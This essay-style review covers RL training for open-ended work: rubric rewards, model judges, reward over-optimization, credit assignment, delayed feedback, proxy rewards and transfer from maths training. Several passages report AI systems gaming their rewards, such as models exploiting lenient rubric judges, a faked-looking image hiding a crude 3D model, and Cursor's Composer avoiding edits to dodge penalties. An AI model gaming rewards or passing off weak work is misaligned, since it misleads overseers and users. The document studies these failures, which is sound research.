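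People preferred stories by the trained 4-billion-parameter model to those by the original model 70.5 per cent of the time. On a fiction test that GPT-5.2 judged, the trained model's win rate against the original reached about 75 per cent after 1,300 steps, while the win rate from training with a fixed rubric levelled off between 55 and 65 per cent. But on another writing test, the two methods scored almost the same, at 80.9 and 80.3, up from 77.0 before training.

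*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) is closer to the fundraising case because it trained a model to write research plans. Machine-learning experts preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's in 70.0 per cent of their verdicts (± 5.3 points), and the average mark rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. Because the experts judged only the written plans, their verdicts are good evidence that the plans looked better to experts, but weaker evidence that the research would succeed.

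### A rubric for the night shelter

Suppose a developer scores two plans for the night shelter with a short rubric that uses the weights from Gunjal and colleagues. The first plan would raise £380,000 by selling shares in a new building to local residents, 300 of whom have already promised to buy. The second is a conventional plan that would raise £90,000, assuming every foundation says yes and every past donor doubles their gift.

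| Criterion | Weight | Share plan | Conventional plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divides the £400,000 target by source | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Names the past donors to approach | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Lists ten foundations and their deadlines | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Divides the two employees' time by month | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Includes an event | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Avoids counting on gifts without evidence | 0.9 | Yes | No |
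| **Score** | | 2.6/4.6 = 0.57 | 3.7/4.6 = 0.80 |

The judge has applied every criterion correctly, but the worse plan still scores higher. If the judge also mistook the second plan's confident figures for evidence, that plan would get a perfect score. The rubric and the judge can therefore fail independently, and a better judge would correct only the misreading of the figures.

A poor rubric can be worse than none. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, had GPT-4o choose the better of two responses in 350 pairs. It was right 55.6 per cent of the time without a rubric, but only 42.9 per cent with rubrics that it had written from the question alone. Their method raised this to 73.3 per cent. It works as follows:

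1. A model reads the request and eight sample responses, and proposes criteria.
2. If more than two of the samples meet a criterion, the model splits it into finer ones.
3. The procedure removes criteria that repeat others, or that favour a weak model's response over a strong model's.
4. It stops after 15 rejected proposals and gives less weight to criteria that tend to go together.

The average rubric grew from about 7 criteria to 20. Shen and colleagues also used these rubrics to train two small models on 4,000 ordinary chat requests. On the harder part of HealthBench, the 4-billion-parameter model gained 5.5 points in accuracy and 12.5 in completeness. They report that training rewards rose by up to 160 per cent, compared with 10 to 20 per cent for earlier rubrics. That comparison is less informative because each method's rewards come from its own rubric.

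For the shelter, this method would probably split the first criterion and require evidence for each source of money, which would lower the conventional plan's score. It would do less to raise the share plan's score. If none of the eight sample plans sold shares, nothing would prompt the model to propose a criterion that rewards selling them.

### When the score rises and the work gets worse

RL trains a model to produce whatever earns a high score. At first that is mostly better work, but later it may increasingly be work that exploits the scorer's mistakes. Gao and colleagues measured this over-optimization in 2022. To avoid paying people for huge numbers of verdicts, they used a large reward model in place of human judges to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models on most of these labels, optimized a language model against one of the small models, and checked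 the results with the large one.

The small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose, peaked and fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's output probabilities have moved from the original's. The gain in the large model's score was close to

d(α − β·log d) for RL, and d(α − β·d) for choosing the best of n attempts.

Here α describes the early improvement and β the damage from optimizing too far. The second formula peaks at d = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 attempts. At d = 5, the gain is zero. Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak, although *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no clear law for the amount of data.

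Random error alone would not normally cause such a fall. Gao and colleagues show that if quality and error are independent and both follow a normal distribution, the real share of any apparent gain is

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error).

When quality and grading error have equal variances, half of every apparent gain is real, and quality never declines. A decline therefore suggests systematic error or random errors with an unusual distribution. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) adds that quality can fall from the start or rise throughout, depending on which behaviour the error favours.

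When a model is trained on rubrics, the training judge's score can keep rising while a stronger judge's score falls. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model on questions from a different test. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score rose to 72 per cent. In a similar run on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5 to about 46 per cent by step 600.

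Yang and colleagues then removed a random 30 to 50 per cent of the criteria at each step, so that the model couldn't rely on any one of them. In the science run, this reduced the fall from 21.5 points to between 16 and 18. The peaks hardly changed, so a developer who can afford occasional checks by a stronger judge could do about as well by stopping training at the peak. The stronger judge cost 20 times as much per token, so using it every 20 steps is affordable, but using it for every attempt is much harder to justify.

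A stronger judge during training is less likely to reward answers that don't meet the rubric. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model with either GPT-4o mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Every 25 steps, three leading models checked the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to accept. In medicine, the share that all three rejected rose from 39 to 65 per cent with the weaker judge, but stayed between 15 and 21 per cent with the stronger one.

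Both judges made the same kinds of mistake. They accepted responses that met only part of a criterion, treated unstated points as stated, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. With the shelter's rubric, a judge might accept a list of ten foundations even though half the deadlines are missing.

### Faults outside the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues also tested what happens when the judge applies the rubric well but the rubric leaves something out. The three leading models compared responses from before and after medical training that used the stronger judge. They preferred the trained model's response for 85.8 per cent of questions when given the rubric, but preferred the original model's response for 78.4 per cent without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 after training, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

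The rubrics' weighting probably explains this. About 90 per cent of the weight rewarded a response for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9 per cent penalised errors or unwanted content. In the shelter's rubric, 80 per cent of the weight rewards inclusion. Listing what a plan should contain is much easier than listing all the ways it could go wrong.

The evidence from HealthBench is also weaker because 76 per cent of the rubric weight rewards answers for what they include. Some of the gains that Gunjal, Shen and others report there could come from longer answers that mention more things. The human preferences in the story and research-plan studies are better evidence because people judged the work as a whole. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting only once and used models to judge the comparison without rubrics, so the size of the decline is uncertain.

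Developers are trying to fix this before and during training. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing a rubric's defects before RL. *STAR-GRPO* (2026) adds a second judge that doesn't see the rubric and uses its assessment to decide how far to trust each rubric score. The final rubric score was slightly lower than with ordinary training (0.549 versus 0.564), but an independent evaluator judged the responses to be better.

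Software tests also miss some problems. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, found in *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) that maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass automatic tests. It asked four maintainers of three software projects to review 296 such changes without knowing who wrote them. Some changes failed to solve the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were too long or ignored the project's conventions.

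Maintainers also disagree with past decisions, accepting only 68 per cent of a sample of human-written changes that their projects had already adopted. METR allowed for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68 per cent, so a rate of 34 per cent would become 50. The adjusted rates were still, on average, 24 percentage points lower than the models' test scores.

METR does not conclude that AI cannot pass review. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a programmer would normally revise the change after the first review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Still, the result shows that part of programming is open-ended. Tests can show that the shelter's donation function gives the right totals, but the next programmer also has to be able to read it.

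### A judge that overrated newer models

In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a test of a model judge on finished professional work. The test used the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 freelance projects, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The judge was an AI agent that opened the AI's work and a professional's in real applications and decided whether a client would accept the AI's version. People had accepted 3.3 per cent of the work by four earlier models, and the developers adjusted the judge's threshold until it accepted about the same share. They then used the judge to grade work by two newer models.

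| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

For GPT-5.5, these rates mean that people accepted 15 of 240 projects and the judge accepted 43. Even if the judge accepted all 15 that people did, the other 28, or 65 per cent of its acceptances, were wrong. A developer who used this judge to choose training examples would therefore keep mostly unacceptable work.

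Judging a project takes many of the same skills as doing it. One project asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and had no surface textures. The judge had to open the 3D model in the right program and inspect it to discover this, and current agents are still poor at using such software.

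Yet the judge put the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means an identical order. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) found a similar pattern when a model judge and a person rated computer code. Their rankings largely agreed, but the judge reported a difference in quality 2.8 times as large as the person did. The comparison involved only one person and 20 pairs, too few to show which of them was wrong.

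*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that applying the same correction for judge error to several models can reverse a comparison between them while making the result look very certain. The correction fails when the judge makes different mistakes about different models, as it did with the newer models in the paper.

### Better judges and useful critics

Judges may improve along with the models they grade. In the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, GPT-4o mini agreed with the panel of leading models on 83 per cent of medical criteria, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92 per cent. But as the work improves, its remaining faults may be harder to see, and training depends on judges improving fast enough to find them. The Remote Labor Index judge was itself a leading agent, and it did worst on the newest work.

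Another reply is that checking is often easier than doing. The story experiment supports this, since a model could pick out better stories than it usually wrote. The Center for AI Safety put imperfect checking to use in a worker-critic loop, where one agent does the project and a separate agent reviews it as a demanding client would. The first agent then revises the work until the critic approves it or the budget runs out. The Center says the loop improved results but gives no figure for the improvement.

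A critic can help an agent improve its work even when it would make a poor final judge. Suppose a floor plan has ten faults and the critic can detect six. After several rounds of feedback, the agent may fix all six, which makes the plan much better, but the critic will then accept it with four faults remaining. If those four are visible only in software the critic can't use, further rounds won't remove them.

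### When ranking is enough

GRPO only compares attempts at the same task with each other, so RL can in principle work with a judge that accepts far too many attempts. But the judge has to rank those attempts correctly, and ranking models or unrelated responses well doesn't show that it can.

Suppose a judge gives eight plans for a hospital charity 8 points each and eight plans for the night shelter 4 points each. If the hospital plans are better, the scores will correlate well with quality across all 16. But within each group every plan has the same score, so the model learns nothing.

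Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested GPT-5 as a judge on 5,000 requests with four responses each. The correlation between GPT-5's scores and the reference scores was 0.47 overall but only 0.27 among responses to the same request. GPT-5 picked the best response 31.6 per cent of the time, compared with about 25 per cent for a random choice. Its choices achieved only 21 per cent of the improvement that perfect choices would have brought.

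Ties caused much of the problem. GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, so two-thirds of comparisons were tied. When Landesberg asked it to compare two responses directly, it achieved 61 per cent of the possible improvement, compared with 21 per cent from separate scores on the same pairs. Some of the pairs were very easy, which raises both figures. The study tested choices among finished responses rather than training, but it supports Motwani and colleagues' use of direct comparisons.

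Judges that do well on pairs of responses may do worse on larger groups. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) found that judges were less accurate when they had to pick a sound piece of research from among four to seven faulty alternatives than when they compared it with only one. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that a reward's accuracy among the best responses matters most for training. A judge that easily separates terrible plans from decent ones may help little once a model writes only decent ones.

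Ranking also fails when attempts differ in a feature that the judge gets wrong. If one attempt at the bathroom project has a faked picture and another has a genuine but plain one, the judge may rank the fake higher, and training then makes faking more common. A ranking cannot show whether the best attempt is good enough for a client.

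## One verdict per attempt, and verdicts that come late

A model learns little from a single verdict at the end of a long attempt, even if that verdict is perfectly accurate. In open-ended work, the verdict may also come months after the attempt. Spending more money can produce more verdicts but does much less to speed them up.

### How much a verdict can teach

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AIGI, 2025), Toby Ord compares how many bits of information a model can learn from in pretraining and in RL. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

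In pretraining, every token supplies some information. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, which is the most a model that knows nothing could learn from it. A partly trained model can already predict much of the text, so Ord estimates that it learns about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining. As a rough check, he estimates that GPT-4 had 10¹² parameters and trained on 10¹³ tokens, which gives it about 3 bits of storage per token.

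In RL with a pass-or-fail reward, the model gets one verdict per attempt. DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 12,000 tokens per problem on AIME, a mathematics competition, and a later version wrote about 23,000. If an attempt takes 10,000 tokens and its verdict carries one bit, the model gets 0.0001 bits per token, 30,000 times less than in pretraining. Ord guesses that an agent writes about a million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour or two, which would make the gap a hundred times larger.

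A verdict carries a full bit only if success and failure are equally likely. If the model succeeds with probability p, the verdict carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

| Success rate | Bits per verdict | Bits per token, at 10,000 tokens per attempt | Pretraining gives more by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.0001 | 30,000 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.000047 | 64,000 |
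| 1% | 0.08 | 0.000008 | 370,000 |

The formula is symmetrical, so a model that succeeds 99 per cent of the time also gets 0.08 bits per verdict. Ord points out that, as a result, it takes a lot of compute to train a model from good to highly reliable. A model with a 1 per cent success rate fails all eight attempts at a task 92 per cent of the time, and when it does, it learns nothing from the group under GRPO.

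This is why developers use RL after pretraining and not in place of it. An untrained model guessing among 100,000 tokens would need about 100,000 guesses to find the right next token once, whereas a training text contains that token.

### Why a few bits can be enough

By this count, a whole RL run provides very little information. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* estimates that the 5.3 million attempts used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero supplied 5.3 million bits, or about 660 kilobytes. Yet RL has brought large gains in mathematics and programming, often within a few thousand training steps.

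The likely explanation is that those bits are about the outcome the developer wants. At 3 bits per token, a 5,000-token fundraising plan contains about 15,000 bits, but most of them are about wording, layout and donors' names. A verdict on whether the plan reached its target adds a single bit about that outcome.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues give a similar account in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026). A worked example doesn't show which of its features led to success, so a model trained to imitate it has to learn all of them. In reinforcement learning, useful features correlate with higher rewards over many attempts, while the effects of irrelevant ones average out.

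Researchers tested how small a change reinforcement learning (RL) needs to make by freezing a model with 7.6 billion parameters and training only a small number of added ones. With 13 trained parameters, which take up 26 bytes, RL raised the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, from 76 to 91 per cent. Imitation with the same 13 parameters reached 83 per cent. With 120 parameters, RL reached 95 per cent and imitation 84.

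Some of that gain may come from learning how to present an answer, because the same model started at 88 per cent under a different set-up. The team also notes that this family of models may have seen similar problems in pretraining. But training 13 parameters raised the average score across six mathematics tests from 40.3 to 50.1, about two-thirds of the gain from training all 7.6 billion. Much of what RL taught the model was therefore a small adjustment to abilities it already had.

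That account also explains why the gains from RL tend to be narrow. A verdict on a proof contains no information about donors. Pretraining looks more general because ordinary text covers thousands of subjects, including many that no developer was thinking of. Ord expects RL to produce deep skill in the areas developers choose and fewer surprises elsewhere, and recalls that DeepMind's program for the board game Go could beat any human but couldn't play noughts and crosses against a child. (How far training on checkable tasks helps with other work is a question for experiments.)

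In open-ended work, however, a few bits are enough only if they are about the quality of the work. If half of all fundraising plans are good, a verdict from the reader who accepts 85 per cent of good plans and 30 per cent of bad ones carries 0.98 bits. Only 0.24 of those bits are information about whether the plan is good, and the rest reflect her mistakes.

A finer score can carry more than one bit, although Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it. According to *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), it is still an open question when a model needs richer feedback than pass-or-fail rewards.

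### The cost of scaling up RL

Ord also argues that using more compute for RL brings poor returns. He compares RL compute, which a developer uses in this stage of training, with inference compute, which the finished model uses to answer a request. More inference compute mostly means longer reasoning.

Ord's evidence in *How Well Does RL Scale?* comes from two charts that OpenAI published with its first reasoning model, o1. By his reading, a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the AIME score from about 20 to 80 per cent, while the same increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 per cent takes 10,000 times as much RL compute. In a later chart for o3, a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute raised the score from about 26 to 88 per cent, which fits this estimate.

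Developers could afford such increases because they started with so little RL. If RL compute grows from 1 to 10 per cent of pretraining compute, the total training bill rises by only about a tenth. But once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the bill by 5.5. Ord took a chart from xAI to mean that Grok 4 had reached this point by July 2025. He wrote in October 2025 that one more tenfold increase might bring another jump in reasoning, and that cheap scaling of RL would then be over.

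Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that RL helps largely by letting models make good use of longer reasoning, but considers the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure weak, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes and Ord was reading slopes from a few points. Better training methods can also change the slope. In one study at much smaller scale, a newer RL method improved more than twice as much as GRPO when compute was multiplied by the same factor. If the slope in OpenAI's chart doubled, 100 times as much RL compute would help as much as 100 times as much inference compute.

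Epoch AI reports that the cost of a given level of ability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. To score about 27 per cent on FrontierMath, o4-mini needed 43 million tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December, at about a third of the cost. If that trend lasts, a task that needs 100 times as much inference compute will cost what it did originally in two to three years. Epoch AI cautions that benchmarks may exaggerate the trend, since small models trained to imitate large ones do especially well on them.

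I think this dispute shows only that RL can get expensive, and neither side studied work that people have to judge.

A verdict on a fundraising plan is likely to cost more than the attempt to write it. If a fundraiser paid $100 an hour takes half an hour to judge the plan, the verdict costs $50, while an attempt that uses 500,000 tokens costs $7.50 at Mechanize's assumed price of $15 per million.

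### Which decision deserved the reward

A single verdict on a long project also doesn't show which of its many decisions made the difference. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. The training method GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same weight. Zhang (2026) explains in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers, that this works reasonably well for a single piece of reasoning but badly for agents, whose attempts can run to 100 or more turns and hundreds of thousands of tokens. If an agent makes a wrong move on turn 3, then dozens of good ones, and the attempt fails, GRPO penalizes all of those moves equally.

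In a simple model, a project's result is the sum of T independent decisions that matter equally, so each decision has a correlation of 1/√T with the result. With n finished projects, chance alone produces correlations of about 1/√n, so a decision's correlation reaches twice that level only if n is at least 4T. By that standard, detecting the effect of one decision takes about 40 projects if each involves 10 decisions, and about 400 if each involves 100.

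Training gets harder as tasks get longer, even when the decisions stay the same. *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* compared tasks that differed only in the number of steps. Training was unstable on the longer ones. Shortening the tasks helped, and models trained on the shorter versions also did better on longer ones. A developer might therefore train a model on single grant applications before whole fundraising plans, although good applications don't make a good plan if they all go to the wrong foundations.

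Many remedies involve scoring the steps as well as the result. One uses a critic, a model that predicts the final result from the work so far, and each step gets credit for the change in that prediction. If the critic gives the shelter a 40 per cent chance of reaching its target before a meeting with a foundation and 55 per cent afterwards, the meeting gets a credit of 0.15. But the critic has to learn from finished projects, so it doesn't remove the need for results.

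*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines credit for the whole attempt with credit for each step, and weights the two according to how improbable the model's choice was at that step. The method had the highest average success rates of those compared on two simulated sets of tasks.

The most direct way to estimate a decision's effect is to go back to it, try something else and compare the results. Zhang shows that this estimate is unbiased if the developer can restore exactly the same situation and treat both branches alike afterwards. This is often possible with software, but a charity can't return its donors to an earlier state.

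Without such replays, records alone may not even show whether a decision helped or did harm. Suppose a charity phones half its donors and writes to the rest, choosing by a feeling nobody records, and every donor gives. Phoning may work better, because the people it phoned would have ignored a letter. Or letters may work better, because the people who got one would have resented a call. In either case, the other half would have given whichever way they were contacted. The records would be identical, and more of the same kind wouldn't help. To find out, the charity would have to decide at random whether to phone or write to some donors.

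Written comments can show where a fault lies. Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on attempts that may contain hundreds of actions, so a single call to a tool that doesn't exist hardly affects the final reward. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes inserting a short hint at that point, such as a list of the tools that do exist. The hint changes what the model would do next, and training, applied only to that turn, moves the model towards doing the same without the hint. Something similar might work for a fundraising plan. A reader who has already spent half an hour on the plan could mark the paragraph that relies on an unlikely gift with little extra effort, though her comment would still be only her opinion of what went wrong.

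### What parallel trials can't speed up

A test that takes ten seconds can run about 3 million times in a year, one run after another, but a charity that judges a fundraising plan by a year's income can check it only once in that time.

Parallel trials can make up for getting only one verdict per attempt. If 10,000 charities each try a plan, the developer has 10,000 results at the end of the year, enough to average out bequests and other luck. But the model wrote all of those plans before it could learn from any of the results.

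DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, with 512 attempts per step. Running all 5.3 million attempts at once would have produced the same number of verdicts, but only on what the model could do before the first step.

The loss is serious when good choices build on one another. Suppose the best plan combines three unusual choices: selling shares to local residents, persuading a well-known firm to buy the first shares, and opening the sale on the day the firm announces its purchase. Each choice helps only if the previous ones are in place. The model makes each choice in one plan out of 100 and adopts it after one clear success.

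With 300 charities a year, there is about a 95 per cent chance that at least one tries the next useful choice. The model could learn all three in three years, using 900 plans. The developer would need 3 million charities to have the same chance of finding the full combination in a single year, because only one plan in a million contains all three choices. In general, finding k such choices takes about 3/q plans in each of k rounds, or 3/qᵏ plans in one round, where q is the chance of each choice. Parallel trials can therefore replace a few rounds, but each extra choice that must be found in the same round multiplies the number of plans needed by 1/q.

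Starting a new group of charities every month doesn't solve this either. After the first year, results would arrive monthly, but they would always be for plans made by a year-old version of the model. Most successful RL needs fresh attempts from the current model, according to *Q-learning is not yet scalable*, and this is already a serious obstacle in robotics. Collecting as many attempts on a real robot as developers use in RL for a language model would take more than several months, and someone would have to stand by to reset the robot.

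Other situations happen only once. The night shelter can decide only once whether to merge with the food bank next door, and it will never learn what would have happened otherwise. Mergers of other charities provide some evidence, but they involve different people, debts and towns. Most large decisions in politics and business have the same problem. Human experts face this limit too, so it doesn't by itself prevent a model from matching them. It mainly limits how far a model could surpass them through practice.

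### Early signs of a late result

Developers can avoid much of the wait by training on an early sign of the result, known as a proxy. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor does this. It collects users' reactions to the current version of Composer, usually within an hour of a suggested edit, and releases an improved version as often as every five hours, or about 1,750 times a year. In a test against the previous version, the share of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28 per cent, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 per cent.

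Composer also learned to exploit the proxy. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, and it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written, so it began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Jackson and colleagues noticed this in their monitoring and changed the reward. Otherwise, the rate of editing would have dropped sharply. They expect feedback to become less frequent but clearer as agents take on longer tasks and users judge finished work.

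Medicine has used proxies, which doctors call surrogate endpoints, for decades because a trial that waits for deaths or heart attacks takes years. Blood pressure proved to be a good one. Lowering high blood pressure doesn't make a patient feel better, but *Surrogate endpoints* (Ellenberg, 1993) cites trials showing that it reduces the risk of heart attack and stroke. By then, trials of a new blood-pressure drug needed only to show that it lowered blood pressure.

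Irregular heartbeats proved a misleading proxy for the risk of death after a heart attack. Some patients have extra beats after an attack, which the drugs flecainide and encainide suppress. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial gave patients one of these drugs or a placebo. After an average of ten months, NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reports, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3 per cent), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5 per cent). The trial had enrolled patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, so the drugs improved the proxy in the same group whose death rate they raised.

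Torcetrapib, a drug that raises HDL or "good" cholesterol, failed in a similar way. According to *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein inhibitors*, its main trial had 15,067 patients and ended early because more people were dying on the drug. HDL had risen by 72 per cent. *Unravelling HDL* adds that LDL, the "bad" cholesterol, fell by nearly 25 per cent, while the rate of heart attacks, strokes and similar events rose by a quarter. *Beyond Body Weight* attributes the deaths to effects unrelated to cholesterol, including higher blood pressure.

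If a treatment changes the proxy by ΔS, its effect on the outcome is

ΔY = c·ΔS + D,

where c is the benefit that comes with each unit of improvement in the proxy and D is everything the treatment does by other routes. Torcetrapib had a large ΔS and a harmful D. Since D depends on the treatment, a proxy can hold for one and fail for another. *Evidence-based goals in LDL-C reduction* contrasts drugs that lowered LDL and improved patients' health with niacin, which also lowered LDL but brought no such benefit when patients took it in addition to statins.

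A model in training keeps producing new plans, which act as new treatments, and each can have its own D. Suppose the shelter's developer rewards plans by the money they bring in during the first two months. In past records, every extra £1 in those months went with an extra £2 over the year. The model starts proposing urgent appeals, which bring in £30,000 more by the end of February. At the past ratio, the shelter should gain £60,000 by December. But if the pressure puts donors off and later gifts fall £90,000 short of that prediction, the shelter ends the year £30,000 worse off.

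Suppose a small training step makes each attempt more likely in proportion to how far its proxy score S exceeds the average. The expected outcome Y then changes in proportion to Cov(S, Y), the covariance of the two across the model's attempts at the same task. Such a step improves the expected outcome exactly when this covariance is positive, meaning that plans with better early signs also tend to raise more by the end of the year. For pass-or-fail verdicts, this condition is the same as J above zero.

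As with a judge's scores, the covariance has to come from differences between plans for the same charity, not between popular charities and obscure ones. It also has to stay positive as the model changes, but prolonged training on any imperfect score tends to weaken it.

Checking this requires records of both the early sign and the final result. *Heterogeneity of surrogate outcome measures used in critical care studies* gives the scarcity of such records as one reason surrogates in medicine often go untested. They would be fairly easy to collect for fundraising, since charities keep dated accounts. If comparable charities were randomly assigned different plans, and the true correlation between their early and final income was 0.2, about 100 results would put the estimate two standard errors above zero.

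The developer could then train the model every day on early income and use each year's accounts to correct the proxy. That would still allow only ten corrections in ten years. Between corrections, the model could improve quickly at the kinds of plan the accounts already cover, but any new kind, such as the urgent appeals, could lose money for a year before the proxy was corrected.

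## Whether training on checkable tasks improves the rest

If training on mathematics and programming also made a model better at planning a fundraising campaign, the lack of campaign records and the slow, disputed judgments of campaigns would matter much less. Toner wrote in 2025 that fast progress requires automatic grading to work well beyond mathematics and code, the gains from it to spread widely to other tasks, or both. Rubrics and model judges have extended grading with mixed success, so a lot depends on how far the gains spread.

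Her own guess was that developers would find automatic checks for a small additional part of what people want from AI. Models would then generalise well enough to do excellent work in many other fields after training on small hand-picked sets, perhaps hundreds or thousands of examples each. She didn't know whether one set would cover something as broad as being a personal assistant or as narrow as booking a flight.

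That difference would change the cost of training data by billions of dollars. At the earlier estimate of $830 per expert-written task, 1,000 tasks in each of 800 occupations would cost about $660 million. If a model instead needed 1,000 examples of each of the 18,797 kinds of task that Mercor counts in American occupations, the cost would be $15.6 billion.

### What could carry over

A model learns some habits from mathematics that suit almost any work. Toner's examples are noticing a mistake, going back to try again, and splitting a problem into parts. Other skills, such as searching the web, reading long files or working with a spreadsheet, help only in jobs that use them. Some knowledge has no counterpart in mathematics or code, such as which of the night shelter's neighbours might buy shares, or whether a letter to them sounds warm or desperate.

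A developer could separate these with an experiment that trains one copy of a model on mathematics, one on checkable spreadsheet tasks and one on fundraising plans. All three, and a copy without this extra training, would then plan the shelter's year. Graders would separately score whether each plan contradicts itself, whether it takes the right names from the donor spreadsheet, and whether those donors go on to give.

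If habits carry over, the copy trained on mathematics should contradict itself less than the untrained copy, including in other fields. If shared skills carry over, the copy trained on spreadsheets should find the right names more often, and that advantage should disappear when every copy gets a correct list. If only the copy trained on fundraising plans chooses better donors, then choosing donors needs its own training data.

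None of the studies below does all of this, but several hold enough constant to be informative.

### Imitation and reinforcement learning spread differently

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of a 14-billion-parameter model on about 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy learned to imitate a larger model's worked solutions, after the team had removed those with wrong answers. The other was trained with reinforcement learning, which rewarded right answers. The table gives average scores over four tests in each group.

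| Tests | Before training | After imitation | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Science, programming, planning and medicine | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 for the middle RL figure, but the four scores behind it average 51.0.)

Imitation helped with planning and science but damaged simpler skills, such as following instructions about format. RL improved all three averages. Huan and colleagues traced the difference to how much each method changed the model. In a resignation email, the original model would have ranked 14 of the RL copy's tokens differently, compared with 158 of the imitating copy's. Many of those 158 were words like "wait" and "alternatively", which are more suited to working through a math problem.

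This is good evidence that RL on mathematics can improve performance on other tasks, but the size of the gain is probably misleading. The starting model had only been pretrained, so some of the rise in its planning score, from 10.7 to 65.4, may come from learning to give answers in a usable form. A program can also score the answers on all twelve tests, so none of them is open-ended in the way a fundraising plan is.

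Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, also found that RL generalised better than imitation, in their case to harder and easier questions about probability and cause, but only for certain combinations of model size and training difficulty. RL helped when the model already had some competence at the task, which fits the earlier evidence that RL mostly adjusts existing abilities.

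### Law, finance and medicine

In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reached a much less hopeful conclusion. They compared 18 published models with their pre-RL versions on 16 tests. Models trained with RL on mathematics, code or both improved by 11.1 points on mathematics and 5.8 on code, but lost 0.3 points on average across law, finance, medicine and checking facts against tables.

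The 18 models differ in many ways besides their training subject, so the team also ran its own experiment, training a 1.5-billion-parameter model separately on 40,000 mathematics problems, 40,000 programming problems and 40,000 questions from other subjects. Training on mathematics raised mathematics scores by 3.1 points and lowered scores elsewhere by 1.8. It helped somewhat with programming but lowered scores in the knowledge-heavy subjects.

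This result may come from the training questions or the tests rather than a failure of transfer. The copy trained on questions from other subjects also got worse at the knowledge-heavy tests, although it improved at mathematics, so training close to the subject didn't help on those tests either. Some scores look like scoring errors. One finance model fell from 3.3 to 1.3 per cent on a medical test whose only answers are yes, no and maybe. Random guessing would score far higher than either figure, so the scorer probably failed to parse most of the answers.

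The two studies also started with different kinds of model. Huan and colleagues used a model with no practice at reasoning. The small model in Hu and colleagues' main experiment had already learned from solutions by DeepSeek-R1, so it would have picked up habits like checking and backtracking. When Hu and colleagues repeated the mathematics training with a Llama model that lacked this preparation, it gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 points outside it. Two models are too few to be sure, but I think general habits most likely carry over once, early in training, and further practice mostly helps with the subject itself. Hu and colleagues also found that the gap between mathematics and everything else widened during training, then levelled off.

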